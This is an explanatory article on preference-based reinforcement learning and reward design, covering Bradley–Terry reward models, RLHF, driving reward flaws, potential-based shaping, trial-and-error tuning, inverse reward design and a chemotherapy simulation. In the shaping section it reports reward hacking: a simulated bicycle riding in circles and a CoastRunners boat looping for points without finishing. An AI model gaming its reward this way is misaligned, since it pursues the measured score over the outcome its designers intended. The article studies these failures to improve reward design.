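# Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning as an Alternative to Hand-Designed Rewards, and Why It Began with Single Agents

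## Rewards, preferences and the model that connects them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called a reward, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that collects higher rewards. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists competitive games, robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among the fields where the method has had major successes, with the training of large language models as a more recent addition.

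In most applications, a designer writes the reward function by hand. This is hard because a small change in the relative size of two rewards can produce very different behaviour, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. Many robotics tasks need a lot of tuning for this reason. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) removes the need to specify numerical rewards. A judge, usually a person, compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns from many such choices.

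### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Full definitions add a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

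For example, a cleaning robot might work on a row of five tiles. It starts on tile 1, and tiles 2, 4 and 5 are dirty. Its actions are "left" and "right", and it sweeps whichever tile it enters. The state is the robot's position together with a list of the tiles that are still dirty. Without the list, the reward for entering tile 4 would depend on whether the robot had already been there, which would break the Markov property. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, including the one-in-ten chance that the wheels slip and leave the robot where it was. The reward is 1 when the robot sweeps a dirty tile and 0 otherwise.

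A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every tile. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from start to finish, and a segment is a continuous piece of one. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment. If the robot goes right four times without slipping, it collects rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1, for a return of 3. If it goes right three times and then turns back, it collects 1, 0, 1 and 0, for a return of 2. A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, which lowers the first return from 3 to about 2.54. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over slips and other chance events.

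### What a person has to supply

Two older methods also do without a hand-written reward, but both need a competent person to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, while imitation learning trains the agent to copy them directly.

Learning from demonstrations is little help when nobody can perform the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought PbRL to Atari games and simulated robots, gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that inverse reinforcement learning struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

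A comparison requires less of the judge, who only has to recognise the better of two attempts. A score out of ten would in principle carry more information, but Wirth and colleagues doubt that people can convey the extra information reliably. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier to give in some tasks and just as useful for learning.

The judge can compare single actions or whole trajectories. Choosing between two actions in the same state is demanding because the judge has to foresee where each will lead. Comparing two whole trajectories is easier because they already show the consequences, but the algorithm must then work out which steps made one better than the other, a problem known as credit assignment.

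PbRL keeps the states, actions and transitions of the MDP but replaces the reward function with a set of preferences. Some algorithms learn a policy directly from the preferences. Others train a classifier to predict which option the judge would choose. The dominant approach today is to fit a reward model, which is a reward function estimated from the judge's comparisons, and then use it in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Fitting the reward model requires a formula that relates reward values to the judge's choices.

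### From scores to choices

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. The model was used in other fields long before machine learning adopted it. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable applications of such methods.

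Reward learning needs one small change. If the strength is the exponential of a score, the score itself can be any number, positive or negative. In PbRL the score of a segment is its return under the reward model r̂, usually without discounting. For two segments σ¹ and σ², the probability that the judge prefers σ¹ is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

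Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), where R₁ and R₂ are the two returns, so the probability depends only on the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons collected so far:

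$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

Here y is 1 if the judge preferred the first segment, 0 if the judge preferred the second, and ½ for a tie. Minimising this loss means choosing the reward model under which the judge's answers were most likely.

Suppose the reward model already assigns the cleaning robot's two segments their returns of 3 and 2. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is then e³ / (e³ + e²), or 20.09 / 27.47, which is about 0.73. If the judge picks the first, the loss on this comparison is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the judge picks the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. A reward model that rated the segments equally would predict 0.5 and incur a loss of 0.69 either way. The correction is larger when the judge makes the choice the model rated less likely. The slope of the loss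 with respect to the difference in returns has a magnitude of 0.27 if the judge picks the first segment and 0.73, with the opposite sign, if the judge picks the second.

These two segments share their first three steps, so those rewards cancel and the comparison depends only on the fourth step, which moves either right onto the dirty tile 5 or left onto a tile that is already clean. Most pairs don't overlap this much. The loss then pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred segment by the same amount, including idle steps. Only other comparisons, where the same steps appear alongside different ones, can separate the useful steps from the rest.

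### What comparisons leave open

Because the formula contains only a difference, a good deal about the reward can vary without affecting any prediction. Add a constant c to the reward of every step. If both segments have k steps, both returns rise by kc, and

$$(R_1 + kc) - (R_2 + kc) = R_1 - R_2$$

Adding c = 10 to the reward at each step raises the robot's returns from 3 and 2 to 43 and 42, but the probability stays at 0.73. Any number of comparisons between equally long segments therefore cannot determine the zero point of reward, such as whether a step that sweeps nothing is worth 0, 10 or −5. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards so that their average is zero.

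This ambiguity is often harmless. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, the constant raises every policy's return equally, so the best policy stays the best. The ambiguity matters when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the agent gains 1 point per step, and the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. Yet both reward functions predict the same choices by the judge. In the paper's grid-world experiments, the standard method did "catastrophically poorly" without a correction for this problem. One remedy is to make all episodes equally long. Another is to treat a finished episode as continuing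 in a final state where every further reward is defined as 0, which fixes the zero point.

A third solution, in theory, is to compare segments of any length, including an empty one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. An empty segment has a return of 0 whatever constant is added to the rewards, so it provides a fixed reference point. The proof assumes unlimited data and a judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and it is not obvious how a person would compare a video clip with nothing.

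In that proof, a judge who sometimes errs is more informative than one who never does, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two returns are. If a judge saw the robot's two segments a hundred times and chose the first 73 times, the best-fitting gap between the returns would be about 1. If the judge chose the first every time, we would learn only that the gap is positive. Knox and colleagues give an example where this matters. An agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an error-free judge who compares outcomes ranks the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so the agent can't tell from the rankings whether to gamble. Errors provide the missing information only if people's errors really do become rarer as the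 gap grows, in the way the formula requires.

Knox and colleagues also dispute what the judge is scoring. The standard model assumes that people add up the rewards inside each segment. Suppose two short segments from the grid task each lose 2 points, but one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. The model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, whereas most would presumably favour the one heading towards the goal. Knox and colleagues propose replacing summed reward with regret, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones, and leaving the rest of the formula alone. On comparisons that they collected from crowd workers for a simulated delivery task, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the policies it led to tended to be better too. However, regret depends on what optimal behaviour would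 achieve under the reward function that the algorithm is still learning, so in practice one has to approximate it. It also presupposes a judge who can recognise good decisions. Summed reward remains in common use, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the same formula and loss as above.

### The learning loop and its two names

The pieces fit together in a cycle, which *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides into four phases:

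1. **Act.** The agent follows its current policy, which is random at the start, and stores segments of the resulting behaviour.
2. **Compare.** The algorithm selects pairs of segments, and the judge says which of each pair is better or calls a tie. In many experiments a simulated judge stands in for the person: a program that answers by consulting a reward function hidden from the agent.
3. **Fit.** The algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy loss on the answers so far.
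4. **Optimise.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model's output in place of true rewards, and the cycle starts again.

The last step saves questions to the judge, because a trained reward model can score any amount of new behaviour without asking for more comparisons. The cycle is worth repeating because a better policy reaches states that the earlier comparisons never covered, where the reward model may be badly wrong in ways an agent can exploit. However, repetition also makes learning harder, because the rewards the agent is learning from change every time the reward model does. Some projects go through the cycle only once, with a fixed set of trajectories and comparisons.

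Readers are more likely to know this method as "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced PbRL in 2011, and the name RLHF came later, at first for the same idea of learning from relative judgements. Many authors cite the paper by Christiano and colleagues as the origin of RLHF, though that paper uses the term "preferences". Usage has since changed, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the wider category, including numerical ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language as well as comparisons, though they admit that not everyone draws the line there. Both names are still used for the same set-up. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* calls it the standard PbRL framework, while *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning models of an environment's dynamics, presents the same comparison of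 segments as RLHF.

### Several agents

Everything so far assumes one learner. Littman (1994) observed in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an MDP treats any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In a Markov game, several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities, whereas an MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness.

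## Hand-written rewards for self-driving cars

Traffic involves many independent decision-makers, but researchers who train a car by reinforcement learning usually treat it as a single agent and write its reward function by hand. Driving is a good test of this practice because most people can tell a good drive from a bad one, yet there is no agreed formula for the difference. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers report results on standard benchmarks that come with a reward function, and that the difficulty of writing one appears when somebody builds a real application.

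In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied 10 of them closely, which took a lot of correspondence, and found that only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

### What a driving reward has to include

A driving reward should cover progress towards the destination, journey time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everybody outside the car. The right balance depends on whose interests count, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians may disagree about it.

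Even progress is hard to define. The proportion of the route completed, an obvious measure, averages 0.5 both for a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and for one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second. Breaking the law is even harder to define as a single measure, because the penalties include fines, lost time and occasionally prison.

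Most designers give each attribute a weight and add up the results, so they must decide how many metres of progress offset one collision. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. The US Department of Transportation already values small reductions in the risk of death at $11.6 million per life saved (the 2020 figure). Knox and colleagues knew of no driving project that had trained a car on such a measure. Designers who use money would still have to make a judgement, just as the designer of a medical simulation has to assign a number to a patient's death.

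### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight "sanity checks" for finding flaws in a reward function, most of which don't require training a car. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
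| Preference orderings | People agree that one drive is better than another, but it has the lower return |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
| Loopholes | Trained agents show a pattern of bad behaviour that earns reward |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent performs well |
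| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor |

The second check uses the same idea as PbRL, that comparing two drives is easier than scoring them. Here, though, the comparison tests a reward function that somebody has already written. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the 10 closely studied reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

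The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points for fully entering the wrong lane or the pavement, and 0.00002 for total collision damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 mm of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses about 2 for leaving its lane, for a total of 501. The parked car gets 0 and a successful drive gets 1,003.

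The successful drive still has the highest return under the CARLA reward, so a car trained on that reward won't necessarily learn to crash. The flaw matters when the agent can't yet drive safely or can save time by taking risks.

### How many crashes are acceptable

The third check is to find how safe a policy must be before the reward function scores driving above staying parked. Suppose a car earns +1 per metre and −1000 per crash. If it crashes once per kilometre, it gains 1,000 points for distance and loses 1,000 for the crash, so it scores 0, the same as a parked car. If it crashes once every 2 km, it averages +500 per kilometre, so the reward function favours driving at a crash rate no one would allow on the road, even though the penalty looks severe.

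For the general calculation, let A be an attempt that ends in a crash, B staying put and C a successful drive. The indifference point is the probability p of success at which attempting the drive is worth exactly as much as staying put:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

where G is the return. One of the reviewed publications trained a car to cross an intersection, with −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of −10.1 for a crash halfway, −1 for waiting until time ran out and 0.8 for a successful crossing. Solving for p gives 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83. Five successful crossings for every crash are enough to break even, and since each crossing covers only about 20 metres, that is one collision every 110 metres or so.

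None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the reviewers' estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest broke even at about 1 km per collision, a crash rate 2,000 times that of the drunk teenager, which implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between collisions. A designer who gives +1 per metre would need a crash penalty of about 2 million to require even that standard. The reviewers had to assume route lengths and speeds, and their figure for drunk teenagers is rough, but only enormous errors would change the result.

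A designer might defend the small collision penalties by pointing out that a beginner crashes constantly. If every crash carries a penalty in the millions, the agent may correctly learn that it drives too badly to set off, and so never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both approaches require the designer to know the true value, and the second uses the smaller one only as a temporary training aid.

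### Shaping and its loopholes

Such training aids are a form of reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning. Shaping is tempting in driving because the most important result, whether the car arrives safely, comes only at the end. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used shaping, and another two arguably did. Examples include rewards for overtaking or keeping a distance from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes or straying from the centre of the lane.

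These are sensible rules of thumb, but each can be wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The designers of one racing agent reported that it took poor lines around the track, partly because their reward encouraged it to stay in the middle. Of the 10 publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated it from the real objective.

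The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated bicycle had to stay upright and ride to a distant goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap. In 2016, an agent trained by OpenAI on the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a similar loophole. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the boat circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, although Knox and colleagues object to the term because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

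There is a way to give hints without opening such loopholes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

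$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task continues for ever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero (as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded). If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the agent started but not on anything it did, so the bonuses change the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the best policies stay the best.

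If Φ is minus the bicycle's distance to the goal in metres and there is no discounting, riding 10 metres closer earns +10 and riding 10 metres back earns −10, so a full circle earns nothing. With a bonus for approaching and no penalty for retreating, the same circle would earn 10 points every lap.

Designers can easily miss the requirement about final states. If a car keeps its progress points after a crash, the potential at the crash site differs from the potential at the destination, so the points can change which policy is best. A designer can avoid this by setting the potential to zero at both endings and using the true reward to distinguish a crash from an arrival.

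*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant, any change that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Skalse and colleagues later worked out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task. Neither result shows how much a given potential will speed up learning, so a designer still has to find a useful one, for example from distances or subgoals.

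### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually arrive at a reward function by trial and error rather than deriving it from principles. The eight author teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues all worked this way. They wrote a weighted sum of attributes, trained a car, watched it drive, and adjusted the attributes or weights until they were satisfied. This probably catches the most blatant loopholes, and may be why the review found no catastrophic ones. But it also fits the reward to the learning algorithm the team used.

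In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how serious this is using Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

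Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward function's success under one setting barely predicted its success under another. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect in a smaller test of 107 reward functions. One of them produced a total score of 232,055 over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm and 107 with another.

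The same paper reports a study of 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, whose world has at most 36 squares. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Of the final reward functions, 83% led to correct behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

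Many of these mistakes arose because participants rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. Most participants (83%) did this, whereas only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. These rewards seem to rank the situations reasonably, but the best policy under them is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent can collect 0.3 repeatedly by standing at the water, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

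Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on each participant's reward functions with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward function clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward function that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm for one that scored 1,031.

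The participants' incentives may partly explain this last result. They were competing for a bonus that depended on how well their own combination of reward and algorithm performed, so they had no reason to make the reward work with other algorithms. But researchers often have the same incentive when they publish. If a team tunes a reward for its new algorithm and then runs an older algorithm on it, the comparison favours the new one. Trial and error is also the normal way to design rewards in fields other than driving. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had used it for their most recent reward function.

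### The case for writing rewards well

This evidence shows that people usually write reward functions without much method, not that they can't write good ones. Knox and colleagues recommend basing the reward on outcomes, such as arriving or colliding, rather than on the driving habits that tend to produce them. If learning is then too slow, the designer can add shaping as a separate term and report the return with and without it. Trial and error is acceptable for adjusting the shaping term, because shaping helps solve the problem rather than define it. It is also acceptable when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what counts as success.

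Another approach is to accept that the written reward will contain mistakes and to build an agent that allows for them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it produces good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind:

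$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{expected true return in that environment})$$

β represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward the designer wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's reward covers dirt, grass and a target, which are all the training maps contain, but the test maps are 5% lava. An agent that takes the reward literally may go straight through the lava because the designer never penalised it. An agent using inverse reward design infers that the training maps provide no evidence about lava, since a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour there. It samples plausible rewards and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. These agents reliably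 avoided lava when their sensors identified the terrain directly. They did worse when a classifier trained without lava had to label each square first. The labels are not a linear function of the sensor readings, which made it harder for the agents to infer a reward that fitted the training behaviour and to judge how uncertain that reward was.

The driving equivalent would be a car that slows down for something its designers never thought about. But such a car would also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Their tests used simulated designers and simple linear rewards. The Hungry Thirsty study gives the central assumption some support, since people in it often wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones.

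More recent work tries to catch mistakes before training begins. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's comparisons. It applies Kendall's tau, in a version that allows for ties:

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

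P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the infinite-horizon setting, potential-based shaping does not change the score if the compared behaviours have the same distribution of starting states.

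In the driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing, but otherwise agrees with the ranking. The person then agrees on five of the six pairs formed by the four options and disagrees on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The disagreement lowers the coefficient, but no more than any other would, even though it concerns a deadly risk. If the risky policy were left out of the comparison, the problem would not affect the coefficient at all.

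Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When the practitioners had the coefficient, they were 41% more likely to pick a reward function that trained a good agent, and they reported a mental workload 1.5 times lower. Nine of the 11 preferred having it.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. An expert had compared pairs of video clips, and all 11 practitioners could see whether their weights gave a higher return to the clip the expert preferred. Six of them also saw the coefficient, which was updated after every change to the weights. Most other design aids, including those in which a language model writes the reward code, need a training run for each candidate reward function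 and would have been too slow for this test.

Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. With only five or six people per group, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they adjusted their weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

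The researchers then stopped asking people to tune the weights and instead trained reward models to maximise Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient. Soft-TAC limits how much any one comparison can affect the loss, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a prediction that the judge contradicts. A few mistaken judgements should therefore do less damage. Soft-TAC matched or beat cross-entropy on three standard control tasks, and it produced more distinct driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

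Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, leave only the choice of attributes to the designer's judgement. The designer lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", measured as trip duration in seconds. An algorithm then uses a map of cause and effect to choose the cheapest set of measurements that covers all the objectives without redundancy. To set the weights, a person answers questions about pairs of imaginary trips, and each answer narrows the range of possible weights. For a fixed level of precision, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of measurements.

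So far this is a theoretical proposal, with no experiment or user study. The method also treats every answer as final, so a single mistake by the person may permanently rule out the correct weights.

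## Cancer treatment simulations: comparing outcomes that have no natural number

Many medical treatments carry a small risk of killing the patient, so a reward function for choosing treatments has to weigh death against smaller gains and losses. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) made one of the first arguments for PbRL, starting from this problem. It argues that numerical rewards are often "largely arbitrary", and its main example is a chemotherapy simulation whose designers gave a patient's death a reward of −60.

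*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), an extended version of the same work, adds examples from games. In robot soccer, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much. Chess commentators mark moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, which rank the moves without giving anyone's chances of winning. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that some tasks do have a natural number, such as the time people wait for a lift or the distance a walking robot covers.

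### A simulated patient

The chemotherapy simulation comes from Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*. It follows a virtual patient for six months. The state consists of the tumour size Y and the toxicity X, which measures how much the treatment has harmed the patient's general health. Each month the agent chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and the two quantities change by

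$$\Delta Y = 0.15\,\max(X, X_0) - 1.2\,(D - 0.5)$$
$$\Delta X = 0.1\,\max(Y, Y_0) + 1.2\,(D - 0.5)$$

where X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. A tumour that shrinks to zero never comes back.

Suppose a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the maximum dose, the tumour has shrunk to 0.975 and toxicity has risen to 1.25. After a month on a dose of 0.1 instead, the tumour has grown to 2.055 and toxicity has fallen to 0.17.

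Death is random, and its probability in a given month depends on the state at the end of that month:

$$P(\text{death}) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{\,X + Y - 4}\right)$$

In the example, X and Y add up to 2.225 under either dose, so the first-month risk is about 16% for both. The dose matters later, because toxicity speeds up the tumour's growth, a large tumour raises toxicity, and a tumour that has disappeared does not grow back.

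Zhao and colleagues gave rewards of 5 and −5 for good and bad changes in toxicity and tumour size, 15 for a tumour size of zero, and −60 for death. They write that the penalty for death is high because overall survival is the main outcome in most large clinical trials, but they don't explain why it is 60 rather than 50 or 500. They also write that it is unclear how changing the numbers would affect the treatments the agent finds. Cheng and colleagues count four thresholds and eight scores that a designer has to choose.

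Even so, the reward worked well in the simulation. Zhao and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 virtual patients and tested it on 200 new ones. The new patients' average probability of surviving the six months was 0.44 under the agent's treatment, 0.38 under the best fixed dose (0.4) and 0.003 under the maximum dose. The agent gave one patient high doses for three months and almost nothing once the tumour had gone. An arbitrary number can therefore still lead to a sensible policy, although this result doesn't show how many other numbers would.

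### Ordering outcomes without scores

Cheng and colleagues kept the simulated patients and replaced the reward with a rule for comparing two treatment histories:

- If the patient survives in only one history, that history is better.
- If the patient dies in both, the histories are incomparable.
- If the patient survives in both, one history is better if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity during treatment and the final tumour size, and strictly better on at least one. If each history is better on one measure, they are incomparable.

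The third part of the rule is known as Pareto dominance. Suppose patient A ends with a tumour of 1 after a peak toxicity of 2, patient B with a tumour of 1.5 after a peak of 3, and patient C with a tumour of 2 after a peak of 1. A did better than B, but C is incomparable with both. This is different from a tie, because if C tied with both A and B, then A and B would tie with each other.

The rule does not require deciding how much extra toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, but its designers still made other judgements. They gave survival absolute priority and treated a death in the first month as incomparable with a death in the sixth, although most patients would presumably prefer the extra months. A program applied the rule, so no doctor or patient compared any histories.

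### Preference-based policy iteration

The algorithm that Cheng and colleagues introduced learns which action to prefer in each state. It needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. In the cancer experiment the actions were four doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), and the algorithm worked as follows:

1. **Run rollouts.** Start with a random policy and a sample of patient states. For each pair of doses in each state, simulate ten pairs of histories. One history in each pair begins with the first dose and the other with the second, and both then follow the current policy until the six months are over.
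2. **Compare the outcomes.** Apply the rule to each pair of histories. If one dose wins significantly more often, according to a sign test at the 0.1 level, record that it is better in that state. Otherwise record nothing.
3. **Train a label ranker.** This is a model that takes a state and ranks the available actions. It consists of a separate classifier for each pair of doses, six in all, and each classifier splits one vote between its two doses.
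4. **Improve the policy.** The new policy gives the dose with the most votes.
5. **Repeat** until the policy barely changes, or for at most ten rounds.

For example, with three doses, if the classifiers give medium 0.8 of the vote against low and 0.7 against high, and give low 0.6 against high, the totals are 1.5 for medium, 0.8 for low and 0.7 for high.

An older method, approximate policy iteration, also runs rollouts but learns from a state only when one action is significantly better than all the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared it with the preference-based method on balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. With nine possible actions, the older method could use 27% of the sampled states in the pole task and 15% in the car task, while the preference-based method could use 78% and 54%. As the number of actions grew, the older method succeeded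 less often, while the preference-based method did about as well as before. A third version, which used the label ranker but was trained only on comparisons involving the best action, also succeeded less often as actions were added, so the gain came from the extra comparisons. Since the comparisons in these two tasks came from ordinary numerical rewards, the results show that comparisons can be useful even when a reward is available.

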